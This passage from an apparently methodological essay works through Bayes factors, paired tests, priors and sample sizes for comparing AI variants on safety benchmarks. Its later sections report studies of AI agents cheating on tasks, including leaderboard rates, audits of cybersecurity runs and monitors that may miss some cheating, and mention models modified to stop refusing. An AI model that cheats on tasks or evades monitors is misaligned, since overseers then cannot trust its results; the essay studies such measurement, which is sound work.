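Aust and colleagues tested a Gaussian approximation to the Bayes factor on 39 published comparisons of two proportions, mostly from medical trials. They found that it stayed close to the full calculation. The approximation requires that the estimated difference be nearly Gaussian and that the prior be fairly flat over the range of the standard error. A 25-item safety test with one or two failures doesn't meet the first condition.

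### Equal or separate failure rates

Suppose A fails a of n items and B fails b of n, and suppose for now that the two sets of results are independent, as if the variants had attempted different items. Under H0, both variants share one failure rate, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Under H1, each variant has its own rate, with independent uniform priors.

The evidence for each hypothesis is an integral of the form ∫ θ^(x−1) (1 − θ)^(y−1) dθ. This is the Beta function, written Be(x, y) here, and for whole numbers it equals (x − 1)!(y − 1)!/(x + y − 1)!. Write C(n, a) for the number of ways to choose a items from n. Then

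evidence for H1 = C(n, a)·Be(a + 1, n − a + 1) · C(n, b)·Be(b + 1, n − b + 1) = 1/(n + 1)²

evidence for H0 = C(n, a)·C(n, b)·Be(a + b + 1, 2n − a − b + 1)

The first line simplifies because a uniform prior makes every count from 0 to n equally likely. Dividing the second by the first gives

**BF01 = (n + 1)²/(2n + 1) · C(n, a)·C(n, b)/C(2n, a + b)**

If A fails 0 of 25 items and B fails 2 of 25, the first factor is 676/51 = 13.25 and the second is 300/1,225 = 0.245. Their product is 3.2, so the scores favour equal failure rates by about 3 to 1.

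For the direction, stay inside H1. With a uniform prior, the posterior for a failure rate is a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the number of failures plus one and the number of passes plus one. That is Beta(1, 26) for A and Beta(3, 24) for B. The chance that A's rate exceeds some value t is (1 − t)^26, and averaging this over B's posterior gives

P(A is less safe) = (24 × 25 × 26)/(50 × 51 × 52) = 0.118

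So A is the safer variant with probability 0.88, or odds of 7.5 to 1. As in the Gaussian case, the same scores can favour "no difference" and still indicate fairly clearly that A is safer if the variants do differ.

The next table compares these exact results with the Gaussian formulas. The difference between two independent uniform rates has a standard deviation of 0.41, so the Gaussian columns use 0.41 as the prior width τ.

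| Failures of A and B | Odds for equal rates, exact | Gaussian | Odds that A is safer, exact | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 18 of 100 | 2.2 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| 0 and 2 of 25 | 3.2 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 0 and 0 of 25 | 13 to 1 | undefined | even | undefined |

In the first row, the approximation is nearly perfect. In the second, it overstates the direction odds because it treats the observed 0% as A's true rate. In the third, it divides zero by zero.

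Suppose A fails 2% of the time, B fails 8% of the time, and each attempts 25 items. A then has fewer failures than B in 74% of samples, the same number in 18%, and more in 8%. The Bayes factor favours equal rates by more than 3 to 1 in 76% of samples, and a difference by more than 3 to 1 in only 3%. The order of the failure counts is again much more reliable than the Bayes factor, which this time usually favours the wrong conclusion.

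### Only disagreements count

Two variants usually attempt the same items, and pairing their results helps with pass-or-fail scores too. An item that both pass, or both fail, can't show which is safer. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired outcomes, therefore uses only the items on which they disagree. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with an invented comparison of two methods on 20 problems. The new method alone solves eight, the old method alone solves one, and the test ignores the other 11. If each disagreement were a fair coin flip, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would occur 3.9% of the time.

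A Bayes factor can use the same counts. Let m be the number of disagreements and d the number in which B is the one that fails. Under H0, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. Under H1, the chance that it goes against B is unknown, with a uniform prior. Then

**BF10 = 2^m / [(m + 1)·C(m, d)]**

For the invented comparison, the Bayes factor is 512/(10 × 9), or 5.7 to 1 in favour of a difference. The odds that the new method is better are 92 to 1.

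In the 25-item example, A passed every item, so both of B's failures are disagreements. The Bayes factor is BF10 = 4/3, or about 1.3 to 1 in favour of a difference. The posterior for the chance that a disagreement goes against B is Beta(3, 1), and the probability that this chance exceeds one half is 1 − (1/2)³ = 0.875. If all disagreements go the same way, three disagreements give a Bayes factor of 2, four give 3.2 and seven give 16. Exceeding 3 to 1 therefore takes at least four disagreements, however many items the test contains.

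The failure rates alone don't determine the paired result. If A fails 10 of 100 items and B fails 18, the answer depends on how many of those failures are on the same items:

| Items both fail | A alone fails | B alone fails | For or against a difference | Odds that A is safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 18 | 1.4 to 1 against | 14 to 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 13 | 1.6 to 1 for | 30 to 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 28 to 1 for | 511 to 1 |

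If a safety report publishes only the two rates, readers can't tell these cases apart. Item-level results would let them do so without extra testing.

The Gaussian approximation also works for paired data when there are many disagreements, meaning questions that only one of the two models answers correctly. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares two language models on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Their scores differ by 0.46 percentage points, with p = 0.049 by the usual approximation and p = 0.054 by the exact test. These figures imply about 546 disagreements, split 296 to 250. The paired Bayes factor is then about 2.7 to 1 against a difference, while the direction odds are about 40 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring model. The two p-values fall on opposite sides of 0.05, but they differ far less than the two kinds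 of odds do.

### Why the paired and unpaired Bayes factors disagree

For 0 and 2 failures out of 25, the unpaired analysis favours equality by 3.2 to 1, but the paired analysis favours a difference by 1.3 to 1. We can see why by splitting the unpaired Bayes factor into two parts, one for the total number of failures and one for how they divide between A and B.

Under H0, every total from 0 to 50 is equally likely, so a total of 2 has probability 1/51. Under H1, it has probability 3/676, because only three of the 676 equally likely pairs of counts add up to 2. The low total favours equal rates by 4.4 to 1 because two independent uniform rates are rarely both tiny.

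Given two failures in total, the probability that both belong to B is 0.245 under H0 and 1/3 under H1. The ratio of these probabilities favours a difference by 1.36 to 1, almost the same as the paired result. Dividing 4.4 by 1.36 gives the earlier figure of 3.2.

So the evidence for equality came entirely from failures being rare, which is no reason to think that A and B are equally safe. The direction odds hardly change (7.5 to 1 and 7 to 1) because they depend mainly on how the failures are split between A and B.

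Real scores show the same conflict. *Comparison of Large Language Model Performance* tested ChatGPT and Gemini on 83 sample questions from a UK neurology examination. Each answered 78 correctly, but on four questions only one of them was right, ChatGPT on two and Gemini on two. The unpaired formula gives 10.7 to 1 in favour of equal accuracy, while the paired formula gives 1.9 to 1. The smaller number is more believable, because two heads and two tails in four coin flips would be only weak evidence that the coin is fair.

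The paired formula also has a limitation, which is that it ignores the items on which the variants agree. Two disagreements give the same Bayes factor in a test of 25 items as in a test of 25,000, though in the larger test any difference between the variants would be too small to matter for most purposes. If the variants never disagree, the paired Bayes factor is exactly 1.

### What zero failures can establish

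Suppose that a developer only wants to know how safe A is, and A failed none of 25 items. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(1, 26), and the chance that the failure rate exceeds t is (1 − t)^26. Setting this equal to 5% gives

t = 1 − 0.05^(1/26) = 10.9%

A model that passes all 25 items could therefore still fail one task in ten. The exact frequentist upper bound on the failure rate, which uses no prior, is 11.3%. The bound shrinks roughly as 3/N, where N is the number of items passed without a failure, to 2.9% after 100 items and 1% after about 300.

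If A and B both pass all 25 items, the unpaired formula favours equal failure rates by 13 to 1. But if their rates do differ, there is about a 6% chance that they differ by more than 10 percentage points. A tie at zero failures therefore shows little more than that neither variant fails very often.

### Error bars on small tests

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how badly the central limit theorem (CLT) performs on small tests. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They computed several kinds of interval for each test and counted how often each kind contained the true rate. This frequency, called coverage, should be 95% for a 95% interval.

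With 100 questions, the 95% intervals based on the CLT covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For the same set-up, direct calculation gives coverage of about 77% with 10 questions and 50% with 3. Most of the shortfall comes from tests in which the system gets everything right or everything wrong, because the interval then shrinks to a single point and misses the true rate. With 10 questions, this happens in 2 tests out of 11. Bootstrap intervals have the same defect and also did poorly.

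For a single system, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Bayesian interval from a uniform prior or the Wilson interval, a frequentist interval that doesn't shrink to zero width when the observed pass rate is 0% or 100%. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval is safe but wider than necessary.

For two systems tested separately, they draw samples from the two Beta posteriors and compute the difference or the odds ratio for each pair. Fisher's test, the exact frequentist alternative, is again too cautious. It matches a Bayesian analysis whose prior assumes the worst of one system and the best of the other. If system A fails 0 of 25 tests and system B fails 2 of 25, Fisher's one-sided p-value is 0.245, about twice the 0.118 probability that A is less safe under uniform priors.

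The analysis of paired results assumes that each system has a hidden Gaussian score on each question and passes if the score is above zero. The two scores are correlated because a hard question tends to be hard for both systems. With few questions, all the non-Bayesian methods in this comparison had coverage well below the target.

The simulations give the Bayesian intervals an advantage, because they draw the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the intervals assume. Further simulations used other distributions and fixed rates. In those, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide on small tests, but generally did no worse than the CLT intervals. The lowest fixed failure rate was 5%, however, and many harms are much rarer. After 0 failures in 25, the usual 95% Bayesian interval runs from 0.1% to 13.2%, which excludes every rate below 0.1%. A one-sided upper bound avoids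 this because it includes all rates down to zero.

These methods check whether the interval for the difference contains zero, or compute the probability that one system is better than the other, rather than computing a Bayes factor.

### Uniform priors and rare harms

A uniform prior on the failure rate gives a 90% chance that a variant fails more than one item in ten. That is far too high for a harm that earlier variants caused once in a thousand runs. As in the Gaussian case, a poor prior distorts a Bayes factor much more than it distorts an interval estimate.

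Dablander, Huth and colleagues (2021) showed this in *A Puzzle of Proportions* with the same 39 medical comparisons that Aust and colleagues later used. All 39 came from papers that reported no significant effect. The median Bayes factor in favour of equality was 12.3 with independent uniform priors and 4.8 with priors on the log odds, ln(θ/(1 − θ)).

The two analyses differ most when events are rare. If neither group of 100 people has any events, the Bayes factor favours equal rates by 51 to 1 under uniform priors and by 1.4 to 1 under log-odds priors. With independent uniform priors, the expected value of one rate stays at 50% even if the other is known to be near zero, so H1 still predicts a large gap. With log-odds priors, H1 puts most of its probability on the two odds differing by a factor of about 3 or less, which is a small difference in percentage points when both rates are low.

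The two analyses disagree about a large trial of aspirin, in which 26 of 11,034 people on placebo and 10 of 11,037 on aspirin had fatal heart attacks. Uniform priors favour "no effect" by about 20 to 1, while log-odds priors favour an effect by 5.4 to 1. Splitting the evidence into the total and its division between the groups, as for the safety test, also explains this disagreement. The low total favours equality by roughly 150 to 1 under uniform priors, and the 26-to-10 division favours a difference by about 7 to 1.

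Dablander and colleagues recommend log-odds priors as the default. For rare harms, these are clearly better than uniform priors, but their standard version centres the average failure rate on 50% and gives it only about 1 chance in 460,000 of being below 1%. Both hypotheses share that assumption, so it matters less than a bad prior on the difference would. Still, a developer whose variants fail about 1% of items should move the centre closer to that rate.

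A simpler remedy is to keep the Beta formulas and choose a prior that matches past failure rates. If earlier variants failed 2% of items on average, a Beta(1, 49) prior has the right mean. For 0 and 2 failures out of 25, the three analyses compare as follows:

| Analysis | Bayes factor | Odds that A is safer |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, uniform priors | 3.2 to 1 for equality | 7.5 to 1 |
| Unpaired, Beta(1, 49) priors | 1.6 to 1 for a difference | 7.2 to 1 |
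| Paired, uniform prior on the split | 1.3 to 1 for a difference | 7 to 1 |

The choice of prior again matters for the Bayes factor but hardly for the direction.

The informed prior is riskier for claims about a single variant. After 0 failures in 25 items, it lowers the upper bound on the failure rate from 10.9% to 4.0%, as if the variant had passed another 48 items. That extra evidence comes from earlier variants, so the bound may be too low if the new variant differs from them in an important way. Reports used for release decisions should give the bound from the test alone alongside any bound that also uses past results.

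### What AI researchers report instead

Researchers who apply Bayesian methods to AI evaluations rarely, if ever, publish a Bayes factor between two systems on the same items. Most report a probability of direction, which is the probability that one system is better than the other. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for checking whether a new version of an agent has got worse, computes the probability that the pass rate has fallen by more than a chosen margin. The new version fails if this probability is high and passes if it is low, and anything in between is inconclusive. The margin makes this more useful for release decisions than a probability of direction, because a fall too small to matter doesn't count. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses uniform priors to find the probability that one system is more likely than another to answer a particular question correctly.

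*Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) places a new system among reference systems of known ability. It computes the probability of the new system's answers under each possible position in the order, and the ratios of these probabilities are Bayes factors between positions. But each position is a range of abilities between two neighbouring reference systems, so the method doesn't test whether two systems are equal.

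*Don't Pass@k* (2025) counts two systems as different only when their intervals don't overlap. This rule is stricter than an ordinary test. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, 95% intervals separate only when the gap reaches 2.8 standard errors of the difference, while an ordinary test requires 1.96.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute framework for tests that may have 20 or fewer data points. It fits binomial models to pass-or-fail results and compares statistical models using information criteria, which estimate how well each would predict new data. When comparing two systems, it treats separate intervals as a sign of a difference and fully overlapping intervals as a sign of equivalence. Inferring equivalence from overlap is unsafe on a small test, because two variants that each pass three items out of three have identical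 intervals, but with uniform priors each could still fail about half the time.

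## Do rankings on real safety benchmarks hold up?

A published ranking of AI systems can change for two reasons. The first is sampling noise, which shrinks as a benchmark adds items. The second is disagreement about what to measure, which more items don't resolve. Another benchmark, or another way of grading the same answers, may favour a different system.

Suppose A fails 10% of items and B fails 13% on average across many possible benchmarks, but the gap varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 100 items per benchmark, sampling adds a standard error of about 4.5 points, and B looks safer on 29% of benchmarks. With unlimited items, B still looks safer on 16%. On nearly all of the benchmarks in that 16%, the Bayes factor and the direction odds would both be overwhelming, and correct for that benchmark.

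### The same answers under different graders

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five benchmarks of harmful requests, all of which draw their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, meaning a judge model with its instructions and threshold. To separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the grading, they combined every prompt set with every scorer. Each of thirteen freely downloadable models answered every prompt once, and all five scorers graded that same answer, so randomness in the answers can't explain why scorers disagree.

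The scorers differ widely in strictness. On the prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, that benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of answers unsafe, the StrongREJECT scorer about 45%, and the JailbreakBench scorer about 12%. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer looks for specific harmful details. A stricter scorer can still put the systems in the same order, so the authors also ranked them under each combination of prompts and scorer. They left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which barely distinguished between systems, so 20 rankings remained.

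The rankings were stable at the top and bottom. Google's Gemma-2 always ranked among the three safest systems, and two "abliterated" systems, modified to stop them refusing requests, stayed among the four least safe. Ranks varied much more for the seven systems with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5, with standard deviations of 1.30 to 2.57. Randomly ordering 13 systems would give a standard deviation of 3.74. The ranks of one system fine-tuned for finance spanned nine positions.

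Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a system at the end of a list can move in only one direction and systems in the middle tend to have more neighbours with similar scores. Khan and Hadfield-Menell give no sampling intervals for the ranks, so some of the movement, though probably not most of it, could also be noise from small prompt sets. When the prompt set varied and the scorer stayed fixed, the median standard deviation of a system's unsafe rate was 9.9 points. With 100 prompts per set, sampling noise would have a standard deviation of at most 5 points, which would explain at most about a quarter of that variance.

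Swapping the scorer changed the rate by 15.5 points, and the authors conclude that scorers matter more than prompts. But the scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 systems, and the authors call the comparison suggestive. If we count only which effect was larger for each system, the paired formula for pass-or-fail data gives a Bayes factor of 2.2 to 1 in favour of no difference.

Agreement between benchmarks also depends on the type of harm. The average correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.84 for fraud, but only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning, and 0.29 for privacy. Within a single benchmark, rankings on privacy had an average correlation of 0.69 with rankings on other harms. A system's privacy rank was therefore a better guide to its rank on other harms in the same benchmark than to its privacy rank in another benchmark.

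Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat a category as better supported when the correlation between benchmarks exceeds the correlation within them. Four of ten categories pass, but by margins of 0.03 or less. With 13 systems, a single correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.45 to 0.94, so these narrow passes are weak evidence. The large shortfalls for privacy, campaigning and hate are more credible, though they may partly reflect different questions, since the authors matched categories by their labels. The scorers also apply different standards. For a question about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information, some penalise any substantive explanation, while others penalise only step-by-step help.

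### What to do with an ambiguous answer

A ranking can change even when the answers and the grader stay the same. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran 26 small language models, with 124 million to 4 billion parameters, through five benchmark suites, totalling 741,312 evaluations. On the safety suites, a harmful answer scored 0, an ambiguous one 0.5 and a safe one 1. They then recomputed the rankings with ambiguous answers scored 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, or left out. The models always gave their most probable answer, so run-to-run noise did not cause these changes in rank.

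On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the main judge labeled 55% of answers ambiguous. Across the 16 systems compared, the gap between a system's best and worst rank under the different rules averaged 7.4 places. On Simple Safety Tests, which has only 100 prompts, 6% of answers were ambiguous and the average gap was 0.75 places. Rankings also differed substantially between rules on two much larger suites, AIR-Bench with 5,694 prompts and SALAD-Bench with 21,318, so a large number of prompts did not ensure a stable ranking.

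Two systems on HarmBench show how far the choice of rule can go:

| System | Harmful | Ambiguous | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1% | 86% | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22% | 18% | 59% |

If ambiguous answers count as safe, GPT-2 Small scores higher than Llama, 99% to 78%. If they count as harmful, Llama scores higher, 59% to 13%. With 400 prompts, these leads are about 10 and 15 standard errors, so the Bayes factor would be overwhelming evidence of a difference under either rule. The odds on which model is safer would be just as overwhelming, but they would favor GPT-2 Small under the first rule and Llama under the second.

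GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Shaik and colleagues find that most answers labeled ambiguous are incoherent or off-topic. These answers do no harm, but they aren't evidence that the system would refuse a harmful request. The right rule for scoring them depends on whether the developer cares about the harm a system does or its willingness to do harm.

The authors propose multiplying a system's score by its share of unambiguous answers. This is one more scoring rule, and it moves Gemma 2 2B down 17 places on SALAD-Bench. The original SALAD-Bench judge has no ambiguous category, so the authors created one, setting separate cut-offs for each system. The same judge score could therefore count as ambiguous for one system and safe for another. Their other recommendation, to report the share of ambiguous answers, is better because readers can then choose a scoring rule that suits their purpose.

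### More runs of the same prompts

Many safety tests run each prompt only once or a few times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four systems on about 225 prompts, first with three runs per prompt at temperature zero and then with 100 (50 or 20 at higher temperatures). In the three-run test, 81.7% of prompt-system combinations had no failures, but many prompts that had looked safe failed occasionally when run more often. This is expected because a system that fails on a prompt 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three runs in a row, but less than a 1% chance of passing 100.

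Broadwater concludes that running each prompt only a few times underestimates risk, and that more runs change the ranking. Too few runs do underestimate how many prompts can cause a failure, but not the average failure rate. If runs are independent, as Broadwater assumes, the expected share of failures is the same with three runs as with 100. Broadwater also says that systems changed places in the ranking, but doesn't give their ranks before and after.

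The published averages suggest that extra runs would do little to make a ranking more stable. In the three-run test, the average failure rate was 14.4%, and all the failures came from 18.3% of the combinations, so those combinations failed in 79% of their runs on average. After adjusting for differences in the four systems' failure rates, this implies a correlation of at least 0.65 between runs of the same prompt. By the design-effect formula, increasing the runs from three to 100 would therefore reduce the standard error of a system's failure rate by at most 8%, while doubling the number of prompts would reduce it by 29%.

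Three of the four systems had failure rates between roughly 7% and 11% in the three-run test. The lowest and highest of these rates are only about 1.6 standard errors apart, so the order of these three systems could easily change. Repeated runs are worthwhile for finding a dangerous prompt that causes a failure once in 50 attempts, but they are an inefficient way to decide which system is safer on average.

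### A ranking that survived subsampling

Some rankings are much steadier. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) combined seven safety benchmarks into one task, in which an AI moderator decides whether to flag content as unsafe. Each benchmark contributed about 200 items, half of them harmful. Hu ranked five moderators by macro-F1, an average of how accurately each identifies harmful and benign content, then repeated the ranking on 200 random subsets. With only 50 items per benchmark, or 350 in total, 92% of the subsets gave the same order as the full test.

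The ranking was stable mainly because the gaps were large and there were only five candidates. The macro-F1 scores were 0.824, 0.793, 0.733, 0.639 and 0.443, so the closest pair, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, differed by 3.1 points and the next closest by 6. Probably only the closest pair ever changed places. Swapping two neighbours among five lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.9. If this happened in 8% of subsets, the average would be 0.992, which is the figure Hu reports.

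However, 92% overstates how often new items would give the same order. Each subset contained a quarter of the items in the full test, so the two could hardly disagree much. The full test is also only a sample, and its 3.1-point gap may be too large or too small. Both effects can be estimated:

1. If the closest pair swapped in 8% of subsets, the gap of 3.1 points was 1.4 standard deviations, which makes the standard deviation 2.2 points.
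2. For 350 new items, with no overlap, it rises to 2.5 points (2.2/√0.75).
3. Adding the uncertainty in the 3.1-point gap itself, which has a standard error of 1.3 points, brings it to 2.8 points.

A gap of 3.1 points is then 1.1 standard deviations, so new items would reverse the pair's order about 14% of the time. With 100 items per benchmark, essentially all of Hu's subsets gave the same order, but new items would still reverse the closest pair about 8% of the time.

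More candidates would also make the order less stable. Hu tested four other systems but excluded them from the ranking, one because it ran at mixed numerical precision. They scored between 0.813 and 0.863. Including them would create five gaps of two points or less between adjacent systems, and two systems one point apart would swap places in about a third of 350-item tests.

Even on all 1,400 or so items, the two closest models differ by only about 2.4 standard errors. With a prior width of 10 points, the Bayes factor is 2.3 to 1 in favour of a difference, and the odds on its direction favour Gemma by about 125 to 1.

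This order also applies only to a test in which half the content is harmful. OLMo-2-7B came fourth because it misses 54% of harmful items, but it flags just 10% of benign ones. If only 5% of posts are harmful and both kinds of error count equally, OLMo makes about 120 errors per 1,000 posts, while Gemma, the top-ranked moderator, makes about 260. A larger sample with the same half-harmful mix would only strengthen the evidence for this misleading order.

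### Which gaps on a current leaderboard are real?

Gray Swan's test of cheating, described at the start, has a much wider spread of scores. Among 20 systems, the cheating rate ranges from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal reports that the 25 scenarios cover 11 environments and that each version of a scenario ran five times. Some scenarios must have more than one version, because with only 25 × 5 = 125 runs per system, every score would be a multiple of 0.8%, and 1.1% and 4.1% are not.

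The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a low score can depend on very few of them. Astra would score 0.8% if it cheated in 20% of its runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. GPT-6.2 Sol would get its 1.1% in the same way if it cheated in 27.5% of its runs of that scenario. A 7.5-point difference in one scenario is therefore enough to separate first place from Sol's score.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a published interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. This implies a standard error of about 1.7 points, the same as 140 independent runs would give. If there were several hundred runs, the interval probably already allows for correlation between runs of the same scenario. The next table uses this estimate for a rough check of other gaps. It assumes that every system's score carries as much information as 140 independent runs, treats the systems as independent, and uses a prior width of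 10 points.

| Pair, lower score first | Gap in points | z | For or against a difference | Odds that the first cheats less, given a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.3 | 0.3 | 8 to 1 against | 1.5 to 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 to 1 against | 25 to 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Neon | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 to 1 against | 10 to 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | 7.2 | 3.0 | 16 to 1 for | over 500 to 1 |
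| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 16 to 1 for | nearly 400 to 1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 10.6 | 2.6 | 8 to 1 for | 140 to 1 |
| Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 to 1 for | 24 to 1 |

The rows with Astra are the least reliable, because the Gaussian approximation works poorly when the cheating rate is so close to zero. Still, the data give no reason to rank Astra above Sol, though they do support the claim that Opus 5.5 cheats less than its predecessor, Opus 5. A 12-point gap at the bottom of the list is weaker evidence of a difference than a 7-point gap near the top, because a cheating rate near 50% is much noisier than one near zero.

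These figures would be too optimistic if scenarios in the same environment tend to have the same outcome and the interval doesn't account for this. In an extreme case, if the test amounted to only 25 independent results per system, the standard errors would be 2.4 times as large and every z in the table would fall below 1.3. The 62-point gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash would still be more than six standard errors. The leaderboard therefore supports a few broad bands rather than 20 separate places. Gray Swan publishes its results by environment, according to Faisal, so anyone can check whether a gap appears across most of the 11 environments or comes from one or two.

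### What counts as cheating

Other measurements of cheating depend heavily on the method of detection. For UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an automated monitor checked each run for actions outside the task's scope or against its rules. The institute calls its figures lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. If the monitor misses the same share of cases for every system, the ranking stays the same. But if one system's cheating is harder to detect, that system will look safer than it is, and running the test more times won't correct the error.

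NIST likewise warns that its counts of cheating, which come from old logs with uneven numbers of samples, are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) individually audited 1,518 runs covering 22 systems, 23 cybersecurity tasks and three prompts. Under the basic prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Kouremetis contrasts this with NIST's finding of cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but NIST's figure is a share of logs, not of passes. Since 41.5% of the runs passed, his figure is equivalent to about 15% of all runs, still about 50 times NIST's rate. The systems tested and the auditing method may both contribute to the difference.

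The wording of the prompt also affected cheating. The overall rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest warning, though four systems cheated more after a warning. The total of 1,518 runs equals 22 systems × 23 tasks × 3 prompts, so each system apparently ran each task once per prompt. Those four increases could easily be chance, since each system's rate under each prompt rests on only 23 runs, but the overall fall is much better supported.

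Developers' reports can leave out this kind of uncertainty. Kouremetis notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes its pre-release tests, gave pass rates near 100% on Cybench without an audit for cheating. A confidence interval around such a pass rate would be very narrow and would describe only the sampling noise.

### "About the same"

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reports that the two new systems scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. This could mean that the tests showed that any difference is small, or only that they detected none, which is much easier with a small test.

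To support the stronger claim, a developer has to say how large a difference would matter and show that the data rule out anything larger. Suppose that a difference of more than 2 percentage points would matter, and that the old and new variants each fail 20 of 400 items. From the totals alone, the 95% interval for the true gap runs from about −3 to +3 points. The new variant could therefore be worse by more than 2 points, and the developer can report only "no difference detected". With a prior width of 5 points, the Bayes factor for this tie favours equality by only 3.4 to 1.

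Now suppose that the item-level results show that 15 of the 20 failures were on the same items. The variants then disagree on only ten items, and the interval narrows to about 1.5 points either side of zero, which is inside the margin. The same two scores now support the claim that the variants are equally safe to within 2 points, at least on items of this kind. (The number of items that such a claim usually needs is a matter for the next section.)

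A statement about "most tests" can also hide a small but consistent decline. Suppose a new variant is worse by half a standard error on each of 20 independent tests. About 18 of them would show no significant difference, and a developer could accurately report that the variant scored about the same on most of them. But averaging the standardised gaps over all 20 tests would give an expected decline of 2.2 standard errors. A table with the gap and its standard error for every test would let readers do this calculation.

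## How many test items does a reliable comparison need?

A developer can work out before running a test how often a test of that size would settle the comparison. Psychologists call this Bayes factor design analysis. Stefan, Gronau and colleagues (2019), in *A tutorial on Bayes Factor Design Analysis using an informed prior*, do it by simulation. For two AI variants, the steps are:

1. Choose the prior width for the analysis and a threshold for strong evidence, such as a Bayes factor of 10.
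2. Assume a true difference between the variants, ideally the smallest one that would matter.
3. Simulate the scores of both variants on N items and compute the Bayes factor.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. Count how often the evidence is strong and correct, how often it is weak, and how often it is misleading, meaning strong but in favour of the wrong hypothesis.
5. Do the same with no true difference.
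6. Change N until these rates are acceptable.

### The calculation for Gaussian scores

Gaussian scores don't require simulation. Pawel and Held (2024), in *Closed-Form Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors*, derive the rates directly. In the notation used here, BF10 exceeds a threshold k when z is more than c from zero, where

c² = [2 ln k + ln(1 + r)] · (1 + r)/r

Since z varies around √λ with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of this is

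**P(BF10 > k) = Φ(√λ − c) + Φ(−√λ − c)**

With 380 items, a comparison has an 80% chance of producing strong evidence if the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations, the Bayes factor threshold is 10 and the prior width is τ/σ = 0.5. In this case r = 95, so c² = (4.61 + 4.56) × 96/95 = 9.27 and c = 3.04. The signal is √λ = 0.2 × √380 = 3.90, so the chance of strong evidence is Φ(3.90 − 3.04) = Φ(0.86) = 0.80.

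The next table gives the rates for other sizes. The third and fifth columns of percentages are misleading evidence.

| Items | BF10 above 10, true δ/σ = 0.2 | BF10 above 10, true δ/σ = 0.1 | BF10 above 10, no difference | BF01 above 10, no difference | BF01 above 10, true δ/σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19% | 3% | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 380 | 80% | 14% | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 49% | 0.1% | 66% | 1.4% |
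| 1,690 | over 99.9% | 80% | 0.1% | 77% | 0.2% |

Halving the difference raises the requirement from 380 items to about 1,690. The increase is slightly more than fourfold because the threshold c also rises with N. With the original difference, accepting a Bayes factor of 3 instead of 10 lowers the requirement from 380 items to about 290.

These figures assume the true difference is known, which it never is. Pawel and Held distinguish the analysis prior, which is used to compute the Bayes factor, from the design prior, which describes what the planner expects the true difference to be. If the planner expects a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, give or take 0.05, the chance of strong evidence with 380 items falls to 73%, and getting it back to 80% takes about 465 items.

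### Failure rates of 10% and 15%

If A fails 10% of items and B fails 15%, independently of each other, δ/σ is 0.107, as before. The comparison then needs about 1,450 items for an 80% chance of a Bayes factor above 10. Both variants would fail well over 100 of them, so the Gaussian approximation is safe.

The number of items needed depends somewhat on the prior width, τ. Since σ is 0.466, setting τ/σ = 0.5 means that the typical gap under H1 is around 23 percentage points. A developer whose past variants typically differed by 5 points could set τ to 5 points instead, and would then need about 1,150 items.

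Most agent suites are far smaller than this. With the original prior width, the formula also gives the failure rate that B would need for an 80% chance of detection when A fails 10%:

| Items | B's failure rate |
|---|---|
| 44 (the base behaviours in AgentHarm) | 42% |
| 100 | 30% |
| 300 | 21% |
| 1,450 | 15% |

The smallest suites can therefore detect a serious regression but not the smaller change that a round of safety training usually makes. The first row is the roughest estimate, since A would fail only four or five items. All of these figures assume independent items, so if items come in related groups, the effective number of items must meet the requirement.

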